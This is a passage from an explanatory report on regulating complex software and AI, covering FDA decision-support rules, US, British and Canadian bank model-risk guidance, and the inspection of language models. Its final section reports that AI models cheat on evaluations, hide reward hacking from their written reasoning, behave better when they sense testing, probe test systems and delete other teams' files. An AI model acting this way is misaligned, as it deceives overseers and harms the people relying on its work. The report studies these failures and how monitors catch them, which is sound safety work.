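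The FDA also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review its advice. People in a hurry are more likely to accept a computer's suggestion without question.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version, which had drawn criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the old guidance, a risk score for a specific disease failed the third criterion, as the National Law Review's *FDA issues final guidance clinical decision support technology implications software* explains. The FDA still thinks software fails this criterion if it gives one answer instead of options. But the agency now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one answer is medically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The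 FDA could reverse that policy without a new law, and the guidance isn't binding.

### A risk formula and an image reader

One of the FDA's examples is software that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test called BNP. Suppose that a medical journal has published this invented formula for the risk over ten years:

log-odds = −7 + 0.02 × blood pressure + 0.015 × weight in kg + 0.7 if the patient smokes + 0.5 if BNP is high

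A smoker who weighs 80 kg, with a blood pressure of 150 and high BNP, has log-odds of −7 + 3 + 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.5 = −1.6, which is a risk of about 17%.

The software meets the first two criteria because it uses single measurements and facts from the patient's record. Because it produces one number, it gets past the third only under the new enforcement policy. It can meet the fourth if the developer also provides the studies behind the formula. The doctor has time to check the result. If she knows the patient never smoked and the record is wrong, she can subtract 0.7 and get a risk of about 9%.

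If the developer adapts the software to predict a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it as a device. The new formula could use the same four inputs and be just as easy to read, but the doctor would have much less time to check it.

A mammogram reader like the one in MASAI fails the first criterion because it analyses an image. It also fails the second, since the FDA does not count images as medical information, and the third, because it gives a specific diagnostic result. Explaining how the network works could not change this. A one-line program that measured the brightness of a mammogram to look for cancer would fail the first criterion too. The rule depends on what a model analyses, and it often catches complex models because most image readers are complex.

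### Whether readability earns lighter oversight

The FDA would not exempt the Epic model just because it is a regression. Under its guidance, software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional is a device, because it gives a specific result for an urgent decision. The evidence here fits that reasoning. A nurse who receives an alert has little time to study a formula, and at Michigan, seven in eight patients with an alert did not have sepsis.

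The exemption is easier to defend for slower decisions, such as those based on a patient's ten-year heart risk. The doctor has time to check the inputs, consult the published studies and ask the patient questions, and a wrong estimate seldom causes immediate harm. Much of the case for lighter oversight therefore rests on the doctor's time and other information, which a readable formula helps her use.

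The fourth criterion has two weaknesses. One is that software can meet it if professionals are able to review the advice, even if they don't. Experiments on house prices and medical images suggest that people often fail to correct a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works or are given an explanation. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their presentation works for users.

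The other weakness is that the guidance asks developers to describe their validation results but doesn't require anyone else to confirm them. If Epic had sold its first model as a daily list of patients to consider for extra checks, with no alarms and no urgent decisions, it might have qualified for the exemption by disclosing the model's inputs, training data and AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. A doctor could have read all of this and still not known that an independent test would give an AUC of 0.63.

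A readable model can reasonably need less documentation of how it works, but it still needs an independent test on the patients it will be used for. The Massachusetts hospitals tested the more complex sepsis model this way before deciding whether to use it. They needed only the model's scores and their own medical records, so any hospital with the older regression model could run the same test.

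## American bank supervision: from model complexity to consequences

American bank regulators, like the FDA, have had to decide whether simple software deserves lighter oversight, and their answer has changed. In 2011 they listed complexity first among the things that make a model risky. In November 2026 one regulator told its examiners that banks may classify AI systems by how much harm they could do and how freely they can act, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

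Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divide most of the others. Their examiners inspect banks regularly and can criticise a bad practice before it causes a loss.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is usually called SR 11-7, after the number of its cover letter. It defined a model as any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be a loan officer's opinions, as long as the output was a number. The agencies listed many possible uses for models, including valuing investments, deciding on loans and checking whether a bank was within its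 internal limits.

American bank supervisors defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. They wrote that "model risk increases with greater model complexity" and with more uncertain inputs and assumptions, wider use and larger potential impact. They didn't explain how to weigh these four factors against one another.

The agencies said little about why complexity is on the list, but they mentioned two problems in passing. Reviewers may need more technical expertise to check a complex model, and it is harder to make the model's estimates deliberately conservative. On a scorecard, adding points as a safety margin always raises the estimated risk, but in a model with many interactions between variables, a pessimistic assumption could lower the estimate for some borrowers.

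The main safeguard was "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people examine a model critically and get its faults fixed. The agencies thought this required incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks the incentive to challenge it, a statistician who knows nothing about mortgages may lack the competence to review a mortgage model, and a junior analyst whose findings nobody reads lacks influence.

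To validate a model, reviewers examined its design, monitored it in use and compared its outputs with what happened. The agencies asked banks to review every model at least once a year and to validate complex or material models more rigorously. They also advised that changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions, and that a model probably needs work if staff often override it.

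The 2011 guidance warned that spreadsheets and other tools that employees build for themselves, though often simple, are "particularly prone to model risk". Anybody can change a formula in a spreadsheet, and it may lack the documented design of a regression built by specialists.

### How the 2026 guidance sets the level of oversight

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes between the risk that comes from how a model is built and the importance of its use.

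| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Assumptions, complexity, quality of inputs, limits of the data | A boosted model trained on only two years of loans |
| Exposure | How much the bank's decisions depend on the output | A model that covers $20 billion of mortgages |
| Purpose | What the model is for and how important that is | Meeting a regulatory requirement |
| Materiality | Exposure and purpose together | High for a model that decides on most of a bank's mortgages |

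Complexity still matters, because inherent risk "increases with model complexity", but the agencies base the amount of oversight mainly on materiality. Models with high materiality "warrant more comprehensive and rigorous oversight". If a bank decides that a model is immaterial, it may do no more than list the model, monitor its performance and check whether its use is becoming more important.

The 2011 version also called materiality important but gave banks no way to assess it, according to law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's comparison of the two documents, *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

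Complexity adds much more work for important models than for unimportant ones. Suppose a bank replaces its ten-line mortgage scorecard with gradient boosting. The model's materiality doesn't change, because it covers the same loans for the same purpose. But its inherent risk goes up, and the bank should test it more thoroughly, because the agencies say the rigour of testing should match "model complexity and materiality". If the bank used the same boosted model to choose who receives an advertisement, it might not have to do much beyond keeping it on its list of models.

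This fits the evidence on credit models fairly well, since the extra checks a flexible model needs are worth the effort when the model sets a bank's capital but not when it chooses advertisements.

In 2011, the rigour of validation was also supposed to depend partly on model complexity. Now it should generally match a model's "approach, use, and materiality", though the change may be smaller than it looks, since a model's approach could include its complexity. The agencies also accept that reviewers may learn little from the theory behind some models. For these, reviewers can use measures of interpretability or compare the results with those of other models.

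The new definition of model risk covers only "adverse financial consequences". The older one covered any adverse consequences, including damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve had already stopped examining banks for reputational risk in June 2025, according to a note at the top of *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), its letter accompanying the original guidance.

The narrower definition matters to applicants because a bank could follow SR 26-2 carefully and never count their losses. If a scorecard wrongly refuses 200 good borrowers, the bank misses out on some interest, but those families may be unable to buy homes. Fair-lending law and the duty to give reasons for a refusal still protect applicants to some extent.

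### What the 2026 guidance leaves out

To count as a model, a quantitative method now has to be "complex", a word that wasn't in the 2011 definition. The agencies exclude simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Sullivan & Cromwell think the aim was to bring fewer systems under the guidance and to help banks that had been unsure whether particular tools counted as models.

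A footnote excludes two much more complex kinds of system from the guidance. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI can also take actions, such as sending a message or moving money. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". They still expect the guidance to apply to other machine learning, such as gradient boosting.

The guidance therefore excludes one group of systems because they are simple and the other because they are new. Neither exclusion depends on how much harm a system could do, which is odd because the guidance otherwise puts so much weight on materiality. For example, a bank might freeze any account that receives more than five cash deposits in a week. This rule has no statistical theory behind it, so it would probably be outside the guidance even if it locked thousands of people out of their money. Arithmetic like Robodebt's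 would probably be outside it too if a bank used it.

The agencies say a bank's general risk management should determine the right controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover, but they don't specify those controls.

It is less clear whether the guidance covers scorecards. Using a scorecard only takes simple arithmetic, but the points being added come from a statistical method. The agencies say their principles apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models", so scorecards are probably included. A bank that wanted to avoid the work could still argue that ten lines of points aren't "complex". Banks also have less advice specific to scorecards than before, because the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that introduced the new guidance, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

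The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it too if they use many complex models or do business that is unusual for a community bank. The 2011 guidance had no such threshold, although the FDIC generally applied it only to banks with at least $1 billion. The new guidance also drops the annual review, and banks now decide how often to validate each model.

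### The OCC's framework for examiners

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap for generative and agentic systems with *Super Intelligence*, a bulletin that introduced a new framework for its examiners. Under a recent executive order, "super intelligence" is the US government's name for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary customer service chatbots. Researchers normally use it to mean a system far more capable than any human.

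The OCC framework has sixteen components, from privacy and cybersecurity to internal audit. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse increase. Banks may base a system's risk class on those consequences, on "transfer of agency" and on how closely people oversee the system, "rather than the technical sophistication" of it. Transfer of agency is roughly how much the bank lets the system decide and do by itself.

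The OCC thinks, for example, that a simple agent that follows fixed rules and can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents.

Suppose someone sets up the agent, which might be one line of code, to pay a bill whenever an account holds more than $10,000, but types $1,000 by mistake. The agent could send thousands of payments before anyone noticed. The drafting model might have a trillion parameters, but it can't move money, and if it writes a false sentence, an employee has a chance to delete it before anyone acts on it.

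Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors a bank might use to classify a system, including whether people can reverse its decisions, how sensitive its data are and what it has permission to do. The framework also distinguishes human oversight "in the loop", where someone approves each output or action before it takes effect, from oversight "on the loop", where someone monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in.

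Complexity is still part of the framework. Explainability is one factor in classifying a system, and the OCC tells examiners to consider the "nature, consequences, autonomy, and complexity" of a bank's uses. It also recognises that complexity and opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or notice that a system has broken a rule. A complex system may therefore need better monitoring even if its risk class depends mostly on other things.

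Nearly everything in the framework is optional. The OCC writes that classification "may" rest on consequences and that controls "could" become stricter. Banks don't have to use the framework to assess themselves, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework contains no enforceable standards. The firmer instructions are for examiners, who should adjust their inspections to the materiality of each use and not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

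### Four systems under the two documents

Suppose a large national bank uses four systems. A spreadsheet adds up the bank's loans to each company and turns a cell red if any company's total exceeds an internal limit of $50 million. A ten-line scorecard decides on $20 billion of mortgage applications a year, and loan officers review the refusals. A boosted model with 800 decision trees chooses which customers receive an email about savings accounts. An agent built on a language model reads suppliers' invoices and pays any below $10,000 without human approval.

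The agencies have not classified these systems, so the table is one reasonable reading of the two documents. The OCC wrote its framework mainly for systems like the payment agent. The last column applies the framework's criteria to the other three systems for comparison.

| System | Complexity | April guidance | November criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet limit | Lowest | Excluded as simple arithmetic | Medium: an error could hide a large risk, but people make the loans |
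| Mortgage scorecard | Low | High materiality, so rigorous oversight | High: large consequences, with some human review |
| Marketing model | High | Probably immaterial, so list and monitor | Low: a badly chosen email does little harm |
| Payment agent | Highest | Excluded as agentic AI | High: it moves money without approval |

Under both documents, the mortgage scorecard would get closer supervision than the marketing model, even though the marketing model is more complex. It's hard to find a good argument against this. If the marketing model stopped working, some customers would get an email they didn't want, whereas a broken scorecard could lead the bank to make thousands of bad loans or refuse thousands of good ones.

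However, the marketing model is low-risk only while the bank uses it for marketing. If the bank started using the same scores to set credit card limits, the model's materiality would rise even though the model itself hadn't changed. This is why the April guidance calls for banks to keep monitoring models they consider immaterial.

The documents differ most over the payment agent. The April guidance has no advice for this system, but under the November criteria it is one of the two systems that need the most attention. Suppose it pays 2,000 invoices a day with an average value of $3,000, or $6 million in total. If a fault made it pay 1% of them twice, the bank would overpay by $60,000 a day until someone noticed.

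Replacing the language model with fixed rules, such as paying any invoice that matches a purchase order, would make the agent far easier to understand but wouldn't help much. The agent would still fall outside the April guidance, this time because it was too simple. Its risk class under November's terms would hardly change, since it could still send $6 million a day by itself. The OCC's own example is an agent of this kind.

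Changing what the agent may do has a much larger effect. If it could prepare payments but a person had to approve them, its risk class would probably fall, even though the model was the same. At one minute each, 2,000 approvals would take more than 33 hours a day, or about four people's working time. The bank could instead lower the limit for automatic payments or cap the total that the agent can send in a day. A daily cap of $6.5 million would leave room for normal business and limit the damage on a bad day, without anyone needing to know how the agent reads an invoice.

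Suppose the spreadsheet's formula adds rows 2 to 40, and an employee enters a new $9 million loan in row 41. The sheet shows a total of $46 million for that company instead of $55 million, so the cell stays white and the bank goes on lending. Under the 2011 guidance, an examiner could have pointed to the passages on internal limits and spreadsheets. The bank could have replied that a sum is not an estimate, but the question would have come up. The April guidance excludes the spreadsheet, and the November framework doesn't cover it because it isn't AI.

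Neither document gives a formula for combining its factors. The scorecard has larger consequences, but the agent has more freedom, so a bank could reasonably rank either one first.

### Britain, Canada and the Bank for International Settlements

Other regulators have kept a larger role for complexity and excluded fewer systems. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *SS1/23* in 2023. It sets out expectations for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The principles in *SS1/23* cover models "regardless of technology", with no exception for generative AI.

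In the version of its *Model risk management principles for banks* that took effect in May 2024, the PRA asks banks to rate every model for materiality and complexity. For models that use new technology, the complexity rating may also consider how interpretable the model is and whether it might be biased. The PRA has since updated the statement, so some details may have changed.

Under that text, the mortgage scorecard would rate high for materiality and low for complexity, and the marketing model would rate the opposite. Banks use the combined result to decide which models to validate first. Separate ratings show more clearly than a single score why a model needs attention, but the distinction between complexity and importance can still blur, because the PRA counts how often a bank uses a model as part of its complexity.

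The PRA also treats fixed rules differently. If a rule is complex and materially affects business decisions, the bank should consider managing it like a model. Simple rules don't meet that test, however important, but the PRA still expects "sound and clearly documented management controls" for them. The spreadsheet limit would therefore need documented controls in Britain even if it didn't count as a model.

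*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on May 1, 2027. It covers all the banks and insurers OSFI supervises, whatever their size. Its definition of a model explicitly includes AI. When companies complained that the definition was too broad, OSFI replied that it was "intentionally broad".

Canadian institutions will give each model one risk rating based on factors such as the size of the portfolio, the effect on customers, and "model complexity or level of autonomy". That rating will determine how often people review the model, how much documentation it needs and how senior its approver must be. A bank can exempt models with negligible risk from most of these requirements, but must approve and track the exemptions.

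This is a more sensible way to reduce the burden than excluding whole types of system in advance. A Canadian bank could exempt a spreadsheet that plans the staff holiday rota and keep the one that enforces lending limits under oversight. It would also have to rate the payment agent, whose autonomy would raise its risk rating. But someone has to look at every system first, and a large bank may have thousands of spreadsheets.

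The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, published *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what supervisors should do about AI models that nobody can fully explain. It defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a person. The paper gives its authors' views and doesn't bind any regulator.

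Strict explainability rules would in effect ban the most advanced models and might deprive banks of better ways to manage risk, according to a summary on the Swiss banking-law site cdbf.ch. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore suggest that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds suitable safeguards. How much explanation supervisors require would depend on the importance of the use and the complexity of the model. An internal chatbot would need less explanation than a system that makes decisions about customers.

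For models that calculate a bank's required capital, they suggest limiting complex AI to certain kinds of risk or applying an output floor, a minimum below which a model can't push the requirement. If the standard formula gives $100 million, the floor is 70% of that, and the bank's model gives $55 million, the bank must hold $70 million. If the model's estimates are too optimistic, as TabPFN-3's were for defaults, the floor limits the damage without anyone having to explain the model. If the estimates are right, the floor takes away some of the benefit of using the model.

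### Objections to the gap and to optional guidance

For more than six months, the federal agencies' guidance on model risk had no specific advice on the systems that were changing fastest. But by June 2026 examiners had begun asking about AI in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) warned banks that they still had to deal with the risks themselves.

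In September, attorneys general were urging Congress to require more oversight of AI, after the agencies had spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, had just published their own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). By October, banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people who spoke to Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*).

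The agencies said they were waiting because the technology was changing too quickly. They also said in April that they would soon ask for public comments on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. Rapid change is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules, which could be out of date within months, but a weaker reason to leave out general principles. Independent review, monitoring and a clear statement of a system's purpose make sense for almost any technology, and the British and Canadian regulators didn't exclude generative AI from their principles. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, similarly argues that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

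The OCC's framework reduces the gap, but it is guidance for the OCC's own examiners. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC joined the OCC in issuing the April guidance, but not this framework. Two banks with identical payment agents could therefore face different questions depending on which agency supervises them.

The other objection is that banks can ignore the April guidance. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". SR 11-7 wasn't legally binding either, but it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations". Sullivan & Cromwell note that this left banks unsure what would happen if they didn't comply. The agencies cite fifteen years of experience and industry feedback, and say they want to let each bank match its practices to its own risks. A small lender with three simple models probably did waste time on annual reviews that found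 nothing.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that these could hinder oversight as AI risks grow.

Under a footnote to the April guidance, examiners may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". But that is harder to show than a missed review. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank has never had its mortgage scorecard independently tested. Under the old guidance, she could have criticised the bank for that alone. Now she has to argue that the lack of testing is itself unsafe, and that argument will be much more convincing after the loans have gone bad.

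## Large language models: what can be inspected and how they fail

A bank can build a scorecard or an additive model instead of using gradient boosting. If its payment agent runs on a large language model, the bank has no readable alternative, because nobody has built one that can do the same work. Reviewers can still examine signals inside the network, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and the model's behaviour in tests.

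### Why no readable substitute exists

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. The most readable predictor would be a table of what usually comes next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table covering every pair of tokens would need 2.5 billion rows, and one covering every sequence of three would need 125 trillion. Neither table could use information from the previous paragraph. A neural network learns patterns that apply across many texts, but they are harder to read because they are spread over billions of weights.

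Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set doesn't help with large language models, because no known type of simple model can closely imitate one. Reading the code doesn't help much either, because it mostly describes how to train and run the network. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes three other researchers who call these systems' behaviour "an emergent property" that people cannot yet read from the code or the parameters. Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to question AI developers about their own work and halt any part the developers can't explain. But they would not expect developers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can reliably do that.

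### Separating a network's signals into features

The single units of a network are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these mixed signals into "features", each of which ideally has one meaning. It works in two steps:

z = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vz + c

Here x is the list of signals in one layer of the language model at one token, and z is a much longer list of feature strengths. The second step uses the features to rebuild the signals as x̂. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

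‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the use of features, so most of them stay at zero for any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, a layer with two units might have signals of 3 and 4. The autoencoder has three features, A, B and C, which stand for the signal pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the signals as 3 × A + 4 × B or as 5 × C. Both copies are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so training favours C. A researcher then reads the texts in which C is strongest and gives C a name such as "legal contracts".

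If the autoencoder had lacked feature C, the researcher would have concluded that A and B were present. The features people find therefore depend partly on how they set up the autoencoder. People also use their judgement to name the features, which takes so much work that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group related features automatically.

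### Tracing one answer

Features show what is present in the network, but not how the network reached an answer. An attribution graph is meant to show this for a single prompt. *WASD* (2026) describes the best-known method, from Anthropic, which first builds a more readable replacement for the network.

*DifFRACT* (2026) explains the steps and applies the method to an image generator. Researchers replace the parts of the network that process each position separately with transcoders. These are related to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate a calculation instead of copying a signal. Researchers record each transcoder's error and add it back. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how much the network draws on each part of the input, using its values for the prompt being studied. The output stays the same, and the remaining calculation is simple enough to split into contributions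 that add up.

The contribution of one feature to another, or to the answer, is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the link between them, according to *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026). In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. With invented numbers, the score for "Austin" might be:

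| Source | Strength × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 2 × 1.5 | 3 |
| "Name a capital" feature | 1 × 2 | 2 |
| Recorded errors | | 1 |
| Total | | 6 |

The features account for five-sixths of this score, and the rest comes from errors that nobody can interpret.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such graphs as hypotheses, because the contributions are accurate only for small changes around one case. Researchers should test the largest contributions by switching features off or replacing them. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the state to find the capital.

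### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs left out much of what the model did. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), tested a replacement for a small 18-layer model without adding the recorded errors back. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

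*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a replacement score above 80% for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The score is the weighted share of paths from prompt to answer that run through features instead of errors. Someone still has to interpret the features, and the analysis doesn't explain the frozen attention pattern, so the score doesn't mean that people understand 80% of GPT-2's behaviour.

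In the same study, researchers trained a version of GPT-2 to draw on fewer earlier tokens. With this version, explaining 90% of the attention behind each link in a graph took about a sixteenth as many connections between tokens. The version was no smaller than the original, so a developer may be able to make a model easier to study without shrinking it.

Larger models take more computation to trace. According to *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers, the number of features and the length of the text. Doubling the layers, using four times as many features and tracing a text ten times as long would take 80 times as much computation. More computers can handle the extra computation, but people also have to read the resulting graph.

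Features can also be less useful than simpler tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. A linear probe is essentially a logistic regression on the network's internal signals. Because of this finding, the team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Developers nevertheless use internal signals to look for problems before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment that weakened internal features linked to the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that its good results had partly depended on recognising them as tests. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a newsletter piece by akulakov about a later Anthropic model, describes signals labelled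 "desperation" that rose before the model cheated in training and fell once it had succeeded. The label is an interpretation and doesn't show that the model felt anything, but a developer could use the signal as a warning.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Reviewers can read this reasoning without special tools, and it sometimes contains a plain statement that the model is about to break a rule. But the model generated this text, so it may leave out whatever actually determined the answer. Anthropic's alignment researchers therefore check it against other evidence, such as how the model behaves when they change the situation slightly.

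Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or earning a high score without properly doing the task, was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

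| Change during training | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have found about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, and might have concluded that the model was improving. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

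In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A model's capability may be a poor guide to how far its reasoning can be trusted. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what appears in its reasoning than any current model, although newer models are more capable. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not exist yet. He adds that even weaker Gemini models are better at this than OpenAI's models.

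Reviewers may also lack access to a model's reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) left two OpenAI models out of part of its analysis in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* because it could not see their full reasoning. This is the same kind of secrecy that surrounded COMPAS, and OpenAI could end it without any advance in interpretability.

The models whose reasoning AISI could read often cheated without mentioning it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, seldom wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because the amount it writes varies from step to step. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Asking the models afterwards didn't work well either, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

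### Tests that models can cheat on

A hospital can test a sepsis model by comparing its scores with later diagnoses, because the model has no access to those diagnoses when it produces the scores. A language model with computer access can sometimes look up the answers to a test, so a correct answer may not show that it has the ability being tested.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks, each with three sets of instructions, and checked all 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, models submitted the right answer in 41.5% of runs but solved the task honestly in only 26.1%. In 37% of the passes, they had cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing software. This made some models look up to five times as capable as they were.

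When Kouremetis made the instructions stricter, listing the forbidden methods and warning that cheating meant failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the stricter instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from internet searches towards probing the testing system.

AISI uses another language model to read the record of each run and flag actions that fell outside the task or broke the rules. It tested the monitor on known examples of cheating. The monitor can still miss cases, so AISI treats its figures as minimums and also has people review the records before publishing any estimate of a model's abilities. These checks require a complete record of what the model did, but not an understanding of the network.

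### Comparing larger, newer and cheaper models

People often use "complex" for several properties of an AI system that can vary separately. Size is the number of parameters, and capability is what the model can accomplish. Autonomy is how much the system does without approval, which is close to what the OCC calls transfer of agency. Access is the data, tools and networks the system can reach. Developers seldom publish the sizes of their leading models, so most recent comparisons are between newer and older models or between expensive and cheap ones.

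The influential study *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes in three families, all now several generations old. The larger and more heavily trained models were right more often, but they were also more likely to give a wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question. They still made mistakes on tasks that people find easy.

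*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looks at how the type of error changes. It splits a model's average squared error over repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 100, a model that always says 110 has a mean squared error of 100, all from bias. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same error, all from variance. A reviewer can detect the variance by repeating the question, but needs an independent source to detect the bias.

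Hägele and colleagues found that the share of error from variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, but in several, larger models had a higher share. The share describes the kind of error, so a higher share doesn't mean that larger models made more mistakes overall.

Cheating rates give even less support to a simple rule about size. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes 25 scenarios in which AI agents do ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was using. In the tracker, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal reports that Google's lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in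 62.8%.

In this case, a rule that gave the larger model more oversight would give less to the model that cheated more. But the two models come from different developers and generations, so the gap doesn't show that being small causes cheating. Comparisons between models from the same developer are fairer. The table includes some from Gray Swan and some from AISI, whose rates appear in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. It also includes a chess experiment that Ward (2026) describes in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, and a simulation of coding tasks at OpenAI that Socket describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

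| Test | Older or cheaper model | Newer or more expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Chess against an engine too strong to beat | o1-preview: 36% of runs | o3: 88% |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% |
| Gray Swan's ordinary tasks | Claude Opus 5: 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Gray Swan's ordinary tasks | GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73 serious flags | GPT-6 Astra: 34 |

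The more advanced model cheated much more in the chess experiment, where o3 never won a game fairly. In the other comparisons, the more advanced model did about the same or better. AISI ran each model 475 times, so chance alone could explain the difference between 14.1% and 12.6%. Gray Swan's figures are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that range is still well below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

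AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks training methods have a large influence. Gray Swan's results are consistent with this, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Why do models task game* found that models that behave badly on one kind of task tend to behave badly on others too, and suggests developers' priorities may be one reason.

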